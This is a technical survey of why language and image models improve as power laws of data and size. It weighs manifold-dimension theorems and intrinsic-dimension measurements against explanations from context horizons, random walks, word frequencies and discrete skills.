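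Real measurements rarely lie exactly on a manifold. Wu and Maggioni let the inputs fill a tube around a d-dimensional manifold and assume that the average output depends only on the nearest point of the manifold. Their method, which involves no neural network, uses the outputs to find the directions that affect them, then averages over neighbourhoods that are narrow in those directions and wide in all others. With n samples, its squared error falls as n^(−4/(d+4)), apart from logarithmic factors. For a manifold of fixed shape, the required sample size grows only polynomially with the ambient dimension. The proof needs several geometric conditions and at least d outputs per input, so it doesn't cover single-output problems when d is 2 or more.

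The theorem also assumes independent examples and training that finds the best fit, and it differs from practice in two further ways:

- Its network grows with the data. The number of attention heads, the parallel attention operations in one layer, is of order d·n^(d/(2β+d)). With d = 16, β = 1 and a billion examples, that is about 1.6 billion heads if the constants are 1, compared with 96 in each layer of GPT-3.
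- It covers the prediction of a number. To connect it with text, Havrilla and Liao give a partial argument for choosing between two classes, and leave a bound on the usual language-model loss to future work.

### Attention as a weighted lookup

Havrilla and Liao's Transformer also differs from real ones in its attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and does not convert the scores into weights that sum to one. Shi and Liao keep the usual conversion, called softmax, and their proof relies mainly on it.

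They place centres c_1, c_2, … all over the manifold, close enough together that every input is near one of them, and store the value of f at each centre. The prediction for an input x is a weighted average of the stored values, in which centre i has a weight proportional to exp(−M·‖x − c_i‖²). A large M concentrates nearly all the weight on the closest centres. Expanding the squared distance gives

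‖x − c_i‖² = ‖x‖² − 2·x·c_i + ‖c_i‖²

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every centre, so it cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. This leaves a dot product of x and c_i plus a number that depends only on the centre, which attention can compute by comparing a query with a key. Two Transformer blocks are enough for the whole construction. However, its tokens mostly store centres, and its input is a single vector rather than a sequence, so the theorem leaves out much of what Transformers do with text.

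Shi and Liao also trained a small Transformer on 1,024 points of a circle, without building in any preference for nearby points. At first, each token's attention weight was spread widely around the circle. After training, different tokens responded to different short arcs, and 25 of the 127 tokens had appreciable average weight. Training can therefore produce something like the construction, at least on a one-dimensional problem.

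Averaging over neighbours is much older than the Transformer. Wu and Maggioni cite work going back to 2007 in which local statistical methods reach the intrinsic-dimension rate on manifolds. Shi and Liao list earlier results of this kind for feed-forward and convolutional networks. The manifold argument therefore gives Transformers no special advantage in data. Havrilla and Liao claim an advantage in depth, because the number of blocks in their Transformer does not grow as the required accuracy rises. But the feed-forward networks inside those blocks get deeper, and Shi and Liao count the total depth as growing with accuracy.

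A lower bound shows when changing the architecture cannot help. Seo and Kim (2026), in *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity*, study in-context learning, in which a trained network receives examples of a new function in its input and predicts further values without changing its parameters. Their data lie on several separate manifolds, which may differ in dimension and smoothness. They prove that no method of any kind can guarantee a faster rate than theirs for every function in the class, and that a suitable Transformer can match it. If K manifolds have the same dimension and smoothness and equal shares of the data, the rate is

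(n/K)^(−2β/(2β+d))

so spreading a problem over ten such manifolds takes ten times as many examples. Here β can exceed 1, which means that the function's derivatives also change gradually. With β = 8, a function on a 16-dimensional manifold has an exponent of 1/2, the same as a Lipschitz function in two dimensions.

Attention therefore does not cause the slow learning when a function is as hard as its dimension and smoothness allow. The limit is for the worst case, and a particular function can be far easier to learn. For example, a function known in advance to be zero everywhere requires no examples.

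Seo and Kim's bound has separate terms for the number of earlier training tasks and for imperfect optimisation. More tasks help the network find a good general procedure, but they cannot replace examples of a new function if that function can't be predicted from the earlier tasks. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) likewise bounds the error using both the number of tasks and the number of examples in the input. The guarantee is weak if there are too few tasks, no matter how many examples the input contains.

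### A one-dimensional curve that is hard to learn

Low dimension does not always make learning easier, even when the manifold bends gently. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) prove this with a curve (d = 1) that winds past corners of an m-dimensional cube. Each corner is a string of m zeros and ones, and the curve passes them in Gray code order, in which successive strings differ in one digit. In two dimensions the order is 00, 01, 11, 10. The number of corners on the route can grow exponentially with a power of m without the curve having to bend sharply.

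The functions to be learned are small neural networks that compute parity, which is whether the number of ones among certain digits is even or odd. The learner does not know which digits count. Changing any one of those digits flips the answer, so the answer at one corner gives little help in predicting the answer at the next. A wrong guess about which digits count is also hard to improve, because it matches the correct answer at about half the corners no matter how many of the digits it has right.

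Kiani and colleagues consider learners that access the data only through averages of limited precision. This model covers most practical training methods, including gradient-based ones. The number of averages any such learner needs grows exponentially with a power of m. They also prove a version of this result under standard cryptographic assumptions. Neither result depends on the learner's architecture, so switching to a Transformer would not remove the difficulty.

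This does not contradict Havrilla and Liao's theorem. For a Lipschitz function on a curve, the bound falls as n^(−2/3), so halving the bound takes less than three times as much data. But the bound's constant factor includes the number of charts, which grows with the length of the curve, and this curve is exponentially long. The bound therefore becomes useful only with an enormous number of examples.

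Limiting the manifold's volume makes efficient learning possible. Kiani and colleagues show that if the manifold's dimension d is fixed and a polynomial number of samples can cover the manifold closely, a learner can predict well from the labels of nearby samples. Their target networks have a fixed number of layers and bounded weights, which keeps the functions smooth enough for this to work. The required number of samples can still grow exponentially with d.

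They tested both cases with ordinary feed-forward networks. On a 10-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples gave a low test error at every ambient dimension they tried. The winding curve was harder to learn, even though it is one-dimensional. Training on it succeeded only when the ambient dimension was small, despite the network receiving fresh examples at every step.

Real data may fit neither case. Kiani and colleagues cite evidence that the manifolds of some real datasets may be too large to cover with a manageable number of samples. They also found that intrinsic dimension varies within image datasets, and they leave open whether such mixed data are always learnable.

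## Does measured dimension predict how fast models learn?

Researchers can test the manifold argument by measuring a dataset's intrinsic dimension, calculating a scaling exponent from it, and comparing that exponent with how fast the error of trained networks falls. The dimension of a filmed pendulum is known from physics, but nobody knows the dimension of photographs or text, so researchers estimate it from the distances between examples.

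### Estimating dimension from neighbours

Volume grows faster with radius in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius multiplies a disc's area by 4, a ball's volume by 8, and a d-dimensional ball's volume by 2^d. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume therefore lies close to its surface, and a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than its nearest.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, turned this into a method called TwoNN. For each example, they divide the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the density of examples is roughly constant over that short range, the chance that the ratio exceeds t is t^(−d). Half of the ratios should then exceed 2^(1/d), which leads to the short version of the method in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic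 dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026):

d = ln 2 / ln(median ratio)

A median ratio of 1.41 gives two dimensions, and a median of 1.10 gives about seven. Facco and colleagues fit a line to the ratios instead of using the median, and discard the largest 10% of them because a few isolated points can distort the fit.

An older method, from Levina and Bickel, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, uses more neighbours. If T_j is the distance from an example to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from k neighbours is

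d = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T_1) + ln(T_k/T_2) + … + ln(T_k/T_(k−1))]

Suppose an example's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0. Dividing the largest distance by each of the other three and taking natural logarithms gives 0.69, 0.51 and 0.29. These add up to 1.49, so the estimated dimension is 3/1.49, or about 2. An estimate from a single example is very noisy, so the method averages over many.

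Both methods work well on clean, low-dimensional data. With 2,500 points, TwoNN gave 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions. Both are less reliable in high dimensions. The median ratio is 1.014 in 50 dimensions and 1.007 in 100, so a small distortion of the distances changes the estimate a lot. Close neighbours also become scarce. If 10,000 points fill a 100-dimensional cube evenly, each point's share of the cube is about nine-tenths as wide as the cube itself. Levina and Bickel found that estimates are too low in high dimensions, mainly because of this scarcity. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that the shortfall grows sharply as the true dimension rises.

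Noise can instead push estimates too high. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested TwoNN on 500 slightly noisy points from spheres of one to eight dimensions, placed in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were about 2 to 18 times too high, with a one-dimensional circle estimated at 18.7. A noisy circle really is high-dimensional at distances smaller than the noise, so the estimate depends on the distance between neighbouring points. Facco and colleagues added noise in 20 directions to a flat plane and got the expected estimate of 2 with about 1,000 points. The estimate rose when they used more points because the neighbours were closer together.

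Correcting these errors is difficult without knowing roughly what the answer should be. *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer estimator, calibrated on artificial data with the same number of points as the dataset being measured. The researchers prove that, for a wide class of distributions, the estimate converges to the true dimension as the dataset grows. For limited data, they calibrated the estimator over 1 to 20 dimensions for artificial benchmarks and over 10 to 40 for most real datasets. Levina and Bickel had argued that calibration cannot solve the problem, because the error depends on how the data are distributed.

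### Students that imitate a teacher network

Artificial problems give the tightest control over dimension. Sharma and Kaplan created "teacher" networks with random, fixed parameters and trained "student" networks to reproduce their outputs. The teacher had 20 inputs, and they set some of these to zero to control how many mattered, from 2 to 19. The students received fresh random inputs throughout training, so their size, not the supply of data, limited their accuracy.

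Sharma and Kaplan fitted the model-size exponent α_N to the losses of students of different sizes. They estimated d separately by applying TwoNN to 12,000 sets of activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for each input, from the students' last hidden layer. According to the cube argument, α_N should be about 4/d. The estimated d was close to 4/α_N, both for squared error and for the loss used to train language models.

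The agreement with the number of inputs was looser. For each unit increase in 1/α_N, the number of inputs rose by 5.48 instead of the predicted 4. One likely reason is that a random teacher often computes a simpler function than expected for its number of inputs. When Sharma and Kaplan generated 5,000 teachers and kept the most nonlinear, the figure fell to 4.61.

They also built teachers by adding separate functions of three inputs each. With three such functions, the measured dimension was about nine, the sum of their dimensions. But the loss fell with model size as quickly as for a three-dimensional problem, as their theory predicts. A dimension estimate doesn't show whether a problem splits up this way, so even a perfect estimate can make a problem look harder than it is.

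These results are the best evidence that dimension controls a scaling exponent. However, the students were small feed-forward networks without attention, and the exponent describes the effect of adding parameters. The students had unlimited data, so the experiments don't directly measure how many examples a network needs.

Sharma and Kaplan also ran a less controlled test with image classifiers. They trained small convolutional networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, and 4/α_N was again close to the measured dimension. But even the smallest networks did better on their training images than on new ones, so the limited data had already affected the exponent. The power laws were less clear on three other image datasets.

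Other researchers had used stronger networks on CIFAR-10 and found an exponent of about 0.5 and a dimension of about 8. Both numbers differ from those for the small networks but also fit the formula, since 4/0.5 is 8. Sharma and Kaplan caution, however, that the comparison is imperfect. These tests measure the dimension of a network's internal representation, and a better network may learn a lower-dimensional one. If so, the architecture can affect the exponent too, even if the manifold argument is right.

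### Generated and real pictures

In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) varied the number of training examples instead of the number of parameters. They used a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, and capped the dimension of the pictures by fixing some of those numbers at zero. They generated pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 numbers free to vary, and trained convolutional networks to tell the breeds apart. The networks needed more training pictures to reach the same error when more numbers were free to vary.

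In a second test, they kept 128 numbers free and changed the size of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels across. The ambient dimension rose from 768 to 196,608, with little to no effect on the number of pictures needed. This supports the theory's claim that ambient dimension matters much less than intrinsic dimension. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because they resized the pictures by copying or dropping pixels, so the larger pictures contained many repeated values but no extra detail to confuse the network.

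Pope and colleagues also estimated the dimension of real image collections with Levina and Bickel's method, using 3 to 20 neighbours. They tried three other estimators on four of the collections. One, GeoMLE, tries to correct for curvature and uneven density, and another, the graph method, measures distances along chains of neighbouring examples.

| Image collection | Levina and Bickel's method | TwoNN | GeoMLE | Graph distances |
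|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 7 to 13 | 15 | 25 | 7 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 9 to 19 | 7 | 21 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 11 to 23 | 9 | 93 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 11 | 96 | 7 |
| CelebA, faces | 9 to 26 | – | – | – |
| MS-COCO, everyday scenes | 22 to 37 | – | – | – |
| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | – | – | – |

All of these are far smaller than the 150,528 numbers in an ImageNet picture at the usual resolution. But the estimators differ too much to be useful for forecasting. Estimates for CIFAR-10 include d = 7 and d = 96. For a Lipschitz function, the theorem for Transformers implies that halving the error bound takes about 23 times as much data at d = 7 and more than 500 trillion times as much at d = 96. Pope and colleagues preferred Levina and Bickel's method because the others did badly on generated pictures with ten free numbers.

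Their preferred method's estimates also levelled off, at about 30. On 10,000 generated pictures, using 20 neighbours, the method estimated a dimension of 19 for pictures made from 16 free numbers, 28 for 32, 32 for 64 and 31 for 128. Some of the free numbers may have had little effect on the pictures, but an estimate of about 30 could also come from a much higher true dimension. The estimates for MS-COCO and ImageNet are therefore best read as rough lower limits.

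The ranking of datasets by estimated dimension is more useful than the estimates themselves. Pope and colleagues trained networks to separate pairs of classes from MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all reduced to the same resolution. Datasets with higher estimates generally needed more examples, although some of the learning curves crossed when there were few examples. Adding noise to CIFAR-10 raised both its estimated dimension and the number of examples needed, but noise also hides the content of an image, so dimension may not be the only cause. They found a similar ordering with images of letters that they allowed to shift, rotate, shear or change size.

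Dimension is only one of the properties that affect how hard a dataset is to learn. CIFAR-100 has a slightly lower estimated dimension than CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracy at the time was 93.5 percent on CIFAR-100 and 99.4 percent on CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues suggest that the number of classes, which is ten times larger in CIFAR-100, and how well separated the classes are may also matter. They compared how many examples models needed but did not fit an exponent, so their results support the direction of the theory but do not test its formula.

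### Two very different dimensions for text

For language, Sharma and Kaplan used the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had fitted for model size. Dividing 4 by this exponent gives an expected dimension of about 53. They measured the dimension of the activations in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a Transformer language model from OpenAI, and found it was at least 90.

Sharma and Kaplan regard this as consistent with their theory, in which 4/d is only a lower limit on the exponent. A 90-dimensional problem should have an exponent of at least 0.044, and 0.076 is above that. But any measured dimension above 53 would also have been consistent with the theory. They acknowledge that equality would have been more exciting, and suggest that the Transformer's structure or special structure in the data may explain the difference.

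Havrilla and Liao tested data exponents instead. They trained Transformers with 125 million parameters on different amounts of text from three sources: OpenWebText, a collection of web pages; code in the database language SQL; and TinyStories, a set of simple computer-generated stories. The fitted data exponents were all between 0.10 and 0.15, with TinyStories the largest and OpenWebText the smallest. Havrilla and Liao predicted each exponent to within 0.02 using the formula 2/(2 + d), where d is the dimension estimated from the activations of trained models. For OpenWebText, d was 15.56, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.114.

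An error of 0.02 is large relative to the range of the observed exponents, which is only 0.05. Guessing 0.125 for all three sources would have been wrong by at most 0.025. TinyStories had both the lowest estimated dimension and the fastest improvement, which is more informative, but this is one correct ranking among three datasets. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) also predicts the TinyStories exponent without using a dimension.

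| | Sharma and Kaplan | Havrilla and Liao |
|---|---|---|
| Model measured | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | their own model, 125 million parameters |
| Tokens measured | the last token of each of 10,000 sequences | 32 random tokens per document, in shuffled batches of 4,096 |
| Layer | last | last |
| Estimator | TwoNN and versions with 3 or 4 neighbours | Levina and Bickel's method, 20 neighbours |
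| Estimated dimension | at least 90 | about 16 |
| Formula for the model-size exponent | 4/d | 2/d |
| Formula for the data exponent | not tested | 2/(2 + d) |

#### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of estimator probably explains part of the gap. Sharma and Kaplan also tried Levina and Bickel's method on GPT-2 and got lower figures for the later layers, which they thought were probably underestimates. Havrilla and Liao's smaller batches would also lower the estimates, because a point's nearest neighbours are farther away when there are fewer points.

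The choice of tokens can matter even more. When Sharma and Kaplan used the 1,024 tokens of a single passage instead of tokens from different passages, the measured dimension fell from at least 90 to about 7. Tokens from one passage share a topic and most of their context, so they occupy a small part of the space. Havrilla and Liao took 32 tokens from each document, which could have lowered their estimate if many nearest neighbours came from the same document. Shuffling the tokens before dividing them into batches makes this less likely.

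The choice of layer cannot explain much of the difference, since both measured the last layer. Choosing another layer could easily have produced a match, though, because the first attention layer of GPT-2 had a dimension of 50 to 80, which includes the expected 53. Sharma and Kaplan did not count this as a success because only the last layer's activations belong to the prediction of a single token.

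The two formulas also assume different degrees of smoothness. The 4/d formula requires a function whose slope changes gradually, whereas Havrilla and Liao's 2/d formula requires only a Lipschitz function. The same exponent of 0.076 therefore implies a dimension of 53 under the first assumption and 26 under the second, and neither matches the measured 90 or 16. Nobody has measured the smoothness of next-token prediction, and Havrilla and Liao note that a better estimate of it would probably improve their predictions.

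#### Model size and the missing irreducible loss

Havrilla and Liao's predictions for model size were less accurate. With a dimension of 15.56, the formula 2/d gives an exponent of 0.129 for GPT-2, while the observed exponent is 0.076. The prediction is too high, although their text describes it as too low. They swap the symbols for the predicted and observed exponents between the text and the chart's caption, which may explain the mistake. They suggest undertrained large models and the unpredictability of text as causes, and both would make the observed exponent smaller than predicted.

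The unpredictability of text also complicates the successful data predictions. Havrilla and Liao fitted straight lines to the loss on logarithmic scales without subtracting an irreducible loss, which makes exponents look smaller. The corrected Chinchilla fit does subtract it and has a data exponent of 0.37. Under Havrilla and Liao's formula, that implies a dimension of about 3.4, far below the dimensions they measured. Chinchilla used different text and much larger models, so the two exponents need not be equal. But the close match for the small models may depend on leaving out the irreducible loss.

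The theory can also be checked without measuring any dimension. If α_N = 2/d and α = 2/(2 + d), then

α = α_N / (1 + α_N)

so the data exponent should always be smaller than the model-size exponent. Havrilla and Liao applied this to the original Chinchilla fit, where a model-size exponent of 0.34 predicts a data exponent of 0.25, close to the reported 0.28. The corrected fit spoils the agreement, since its model-size exponent of 0.35 predicts 0.26 instead of 0.37. Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger exponent for data than for model size. None of this contradicts the theorem, which gives only an upper bound on the error, but it does count against using the formula as an estimate of how fast real networks learn.

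Some work calculates the dimension from the exponent instead of measuring it. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calculates it as 2/α and gets about 5.7 for language from the Chinchilla results. Because a dimension obtained this way is derived from the exponent, it cannot be evidence that dimension determines the exponent.

#### Measuring after training

Even if Havrilla and Liao's method were accurate, developers could not yet use it to decide how much text to collect. Havrilla and Liao estimated the dimension after training a model on the full training set for 200,000 steps or until it stopped improving. A developer who has done that already has the data and could measure the learning curve directly. Pope and colleagues estimated dimension from the pixels of images, which is possible before training, but text has no equivalent starting point because the distances between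 words depend on how a model represents them.

A forecast might still be possible if a small model gave the same dimension as a large one. Havrilla and Liao describe their estimates as fairly stable, but for The Pile, another large text collection, the dimension rose from 15.56 with a 410-million-parameter model to 20.02 with a model of about 12 billion. In the formula, that change lowers the data exponent from 0.114 to 0.091, a shift slightly larger than the 0.02 accuracy of their predictions. Halving the bound would then take about 2,100 times as much data, instead of about 440 times.

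### Whether text lies on a manifold

All these calculations assume that the data has the same dimension everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this on the starting vectors that four language models assign to the tokens in their vocabularies. They counted how many other tokens lay within a given distance of each token. On a smooth manifold, this number grows as a power of the distance, and the exponent is the dimension. A sudden change in the exponent at short distances is evidence against a smooth, gently curved manifold.

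They found 33 to 68 tokens with such changes around them in each model, out of vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000. Many of these tokens were word fragments or could appear only at the start of a word. The dimension also varied widely within each model. In Mistral 7B, a quarter of tokens had a short-range dimension of 9 or less, and another quarter had 220 or more. The median was 48 at short range and 6 at longer range.

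Robinson and colleagues allow that a manifold with very sharp curves could produce the same results. That would not help the low-dimensional argument much, because sharp curvature increases the constant in the error bound. But they tested individual vocabulary entries, while Havrilla and Liao measured activations that depend on the surrounding text. Robinson and colleagues do prove that context cannot remove every irregularity in the space of token sequences, but they did not measure whether irregular tokens slow learning. A mixture of manifolds with different dimensions would fit Seo and Kim's version of the theory better than it would fit Havrilla and Liao's theorem, which assumes a single manifold.

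Schulte and Rügamer's results cast doubt on the activation measurements. A Lipschitz network layer can't increase the true dimension of the data passing through it, just as smoothly bending a sheet of paper can't turn it into a solid block. But when they measured Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on 10,000 pieces of Wikipedia text, the estimated dimension rose in the early layers. They conclude that the estimates don't track the true dimension, even in relative terms.

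The estimates may still measure something relevant to learning. The true dimension is defined at infinitely small distances, but a network trained on limited data can only distinguish examples that are some distance apart. A layer that stretches a previously negligible direction can raise the dimension at that larger scale without changing the true dimension. If the dimension at the larger scale controls how fast a network learns, the estimates could help predict learning speed, but the theorems about true dimension would no longer explain why.

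## Explanations of scaling in text that need no manifold

A Transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. To apply the manifold argument to text, researchers have to look for a smooth surface among the vectors inside a trained network, and their measurements disagree. Other explanations start from how often words occur in the text and how strongly they depend on words further back. These explanations also lead to power laws, so slow improvement on text isn't by itself a sign of high dimension.

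### More text lets a model look further back

Cagnetta and colleagues base their explanation on which relations between tokens a model can detect. A word twenty tokens back helps a model predict the next one only if the training text contains enough evidence that tokens twenty places apart are related. With little text, the model can't distinguish such a relation from coincidence.

Let k be the distance between two tokens. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, Cagnetta and colleagues compare how often one follows the other at distance k with how often this would happen if the two were unrelated. The differences form a large table, and the strength of its strongest pattern (its largest singular value) measures the correlation at that distance. In real text this strength falls roughly as

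k^(−β_c)

The subscript c, for correlation, distinguishes this exponent from the smoothness β in the Hölder condition, which has nothing to do with it.

A text of n tokens gives these frequencies only approximately, with random errors of about 1/√n. A correlation stands out once k^(−β_c) exceeds the errors, which takes a number of tokens proportional to k^(2β_c). The greatest usable distance, or horizon, therefore grows with the amount of text as

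k* ∝ n^(1/(2β_c))

The other ingredient is how much a longer horizon helps. Let H_k be the next-token entropy given the previous k tokens, which is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach with that much context. As k grows, H_k falls towards a limit H_∞, the irreducible loss, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume that the remaining gap shrinks as k^(−γ). Substituting the horizon for k gives

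excess loss ∝ n^(−γ/(2β_c))

so the data exponent is γ/(2β_c).

| | TinyStories | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Correlation exponent β_c | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.325/(2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.185 | 0.265/(2 × 0.94) ≈ 0.141 |
| Text needed to double the horizon | 3.4 times | 3.7 times |

On this account, models learn slowly from text because distant words are hard to detect and help little once detected. On TinyStories, doubling the horizon takes 3.4 times as much text and removes only a fifth of the excess loss. The same reasoning suggests that a small amount of text is enough to learn how neighbouring words fit together.

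The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use whatever lies within its horizon. If the error within the horizon falls only as n^(−δ), the data exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β_c). Cagnetta and colleagues tested this assumption on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and the error fell faster than the theory requires. They expect shallow networks to violate the assumption, so the formula isn't meant to hold for every learner.

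### Tests on two collections of text

Cagnetta and colleagues trained GPT-2-style Transformers on different amounts of text from each collection, adjusting the training settings for each amount. Most of the models had about 98 million parameters, and the largest had 600 million. They also trained smaller versions of Meta's Llama design on TinyStories.

For TinyStories, the predicted exponent is between 0.172 and 0.198, given the uncertainty in the two language exponents. The measured exponent was between 0.177 and 0.195 on the five smallest amounts of text, but between 0.149 and 0.175 on all twelve. Under the theory, the exponent should fall once the horizon approaches the longest passage the model can read. For WikiText, the predicted exponent was between 0.116 and 0.166, and the eight measurements together gave one between 0.147 and 0.161.

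A more demanding test uses the loss at each context length separately. Losses at longer contexts fall later, because a model needs more text before those contexts become useful. Cagnetta and colleagues divided the amount of text by k^(2β_c) and multiplied the loss by k^γ, and the curves lined up. With the Llama-style model on TinyStories, however, they lined up best when β_c was between 0.6 and 0.7 instead of 0.88. With β_c = 0.65, the formula would predict a data exponent of 0.25, well above the exponent measured for that model. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this.

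The theory subtracts the irreducible loss, but the main fits do not. Both γ and the measured data exponents come from straight-line fits to the logarithm of the total loss, which makes them too small. Theory and measurement can still agree if a model's loss is close to the entropy at its horizon and the fits cover the same range of losses, because omitting the irreducible loss then shrinks both exponents in the same proportion. But the exponents 0.185 and 0.141 are not comparable with the 0.37 from the corrected Chinchilla fit.

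The prediction also requires some training. There are far too many possible contexts to count H_k directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the losses of the model trained on the most text. Other architectures gave consistent values, including Mamba, which has no attention, so γ seems to be a property of the text. For WikiText, though, the central estimate uses only three context lengths.

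The largest horizons in these experiments were a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, while current models read passages thousands of times longer. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) provides evidence about the entropy half of the theory at such distances. They gave four existing language models excerpts from long books and scientific documents, and recorded how much the loss fell each time they doubled the preceding context. These differences don't depend on the irreducible loss, which is unknown. The gain from each doubling shrank as a power law with an exponent between 0.27 and 0.38, close to both values of γ, and they found no distance at which further context stopped helping.

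For computer code and formal mathematical proofs, the gain from a doubling instead stayed level or rose before it fell, so no single γ describes them. The part of the theory about correlations also lacks support at long range. In WikiText, the correlations change slope at around 32 tokens, which would change the predicted exponent for a model that could use context beyond that point.

### Power laws from random walks

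Cagnetta and colleagues derive a power law for the loss by assuming two power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues show that a power law in the loss can appear without any in the data. They linked about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 connections, then generated sequences by stepping from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour. They treated each point as a token and trained a two-layer Transformer to predict the next one. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the probabilities of the steps follow a power law, and correlations along the sequences decay exponentially.

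The excess loss still fell as a power law, with a mean data exponent of 0.749 in fits that included an irreducible loss. The best exponential fit to the same results had a squared error about 24 times as large.

A growing horizon cannot explain this, because the next step depends only on the current point. The network just has to learn a table of step probabilities. A program that counted the steps it had seen would learn this table with a data exponent of 1 once it had plenty of data, so the Transformer improved more slowly than simple counting. Each network read its data only once, and Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that allowing repeated passes might raise the exponent.

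They also simplified real language in stages. They trained Transformers with one or two layers on web text and used the output of these small models as new, simpler languages. The simplest language came from a bigram model, which chooses each token by looking only at the one before it. Two-layer Transformers with the same design and context length then learned each language:

| Training material | Model-size exponent | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the excess loss |
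|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 | 5.5 times |
| Output of a two-layer Transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 | 4.5 times |
| Output of a one-layer Transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 | 4.4 times |
| Output of a bigram model | 0.98 | 0.55 | 3.6 times |
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 | 2.5 times |

The model-size exponent nearly doubles when bigram text replaces web text, while the data exponent stays fairly close to 0.5. This fits poorly with the idea that distant context makes learning slow. Bigram text has no distant context, yet additional data helped only somewhat more than it did with real text. The experiments used small networks with a 50-token context, so distant context may matter more for larger networks.

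Barkeshli and colleagues remark that sequences of discrete tokens have "no obvious data manifold", so the manifold explanation seems not to apply. That is a fair objection to a manifold of inputs, but Sharma and Kaplan's conjecture is about the surface that a network forms internally. Barkeshli and colleagues also raise the possibility that power laws develop in the network's activations, though they did not measure those activations. Their random walks show that a power law is not proof of a manifold, but they do not rule out a manifold in language.

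### Rare words and rare skills

Bigram text still has common and rare words, and the oldest explanation of this kind needs nothing else. Suppose the i-th most common word has a frequency proportional to i^(−z), a pattern known as Zipf's law, and a learner knows a word once it has seen it. After n tokens it has met roughly the n^(1/z) most common words. If z is greater than 1, the words it has not met make up a share of the text proportional to

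n^(−(1 − 1/z))

so the data exponent is 1 − 1/z. Marcus Hutter derived this exponent in 2021.

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, measured z at 0.935 for a small WikiText collection and 0.944 for OpenWebText. When z is below 1, the formula gives a negative exponent, which makes no sense, and the outcome depends on vocabulary size. Single-word frequencies therefore cannot explain the scaling of text in this simple way.

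In a result from October 2026, Enoch and Dohmatob calculated how much error comes from giving the word vectors too few dimensions in a bigram model where those vectors are random and fixed. Their formulas closely matched experiments on real text. When z is below 1, the number of dimensions has to grow in proportion to the vocabulary before this error falls much. More text cannot remove the error, so a model that is too small can look like one trained on too little text.

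Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, apply similar reasoning to skills, such as recalling a fact or continuing a numbered list, instead of words. They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that it learns the most frequently used skills first, and that the k-th skill is useful with a probability proportional to k^(−(1+a)). If learning any skill takes a fixed number of examples, n tokens are enough to learn roughly n^(1/(1+a)) skills, and the excess loss falls with an exponent of a/(1+a). This is the word formula with z = 1 + a. If every skill also takes up the same number of parameters, the model-size exponent is a.

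Havrilla and Liao's formulas imply the same relation between the two exponents as the skills model does, so comparing the exponents can't distinguish the theories, and the corrected Chinchilla fit is evidence against both. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a related weakness in the skills model, which predicts the model-size exponent well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with training steps.

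On the skills account, a model needs about 100 billion tokens to acquire a skill that takes 100 examples to learn and comes up once in a billion tokens, however little text it needed for grammar. Xu and colleagues write that repeated passes over the same text "do not create new rare skills", which would fit the gap between grammar and world knowledge in the BabyLM results.

#### Evidence that learning happens in steps

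Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. A small network, not a Transformer, learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language is weaker. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that called for similar changes to the model's parameters, treating each group as a skill. The group sizes fell with rank as a power law with a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The theory predicted −1.08, based on a model-size exponent of 0.083. Barkeshli and colleagues' refit, which includes an irreducible loss, nearly doubles that exponent and would move the prediction to about −1.16. This is closer to the measured slope, but the measurement is so uncertain that many other theories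 would also fit it.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They found that the loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes, not just one. They suggest that these tokens draw on several skills. This is possible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

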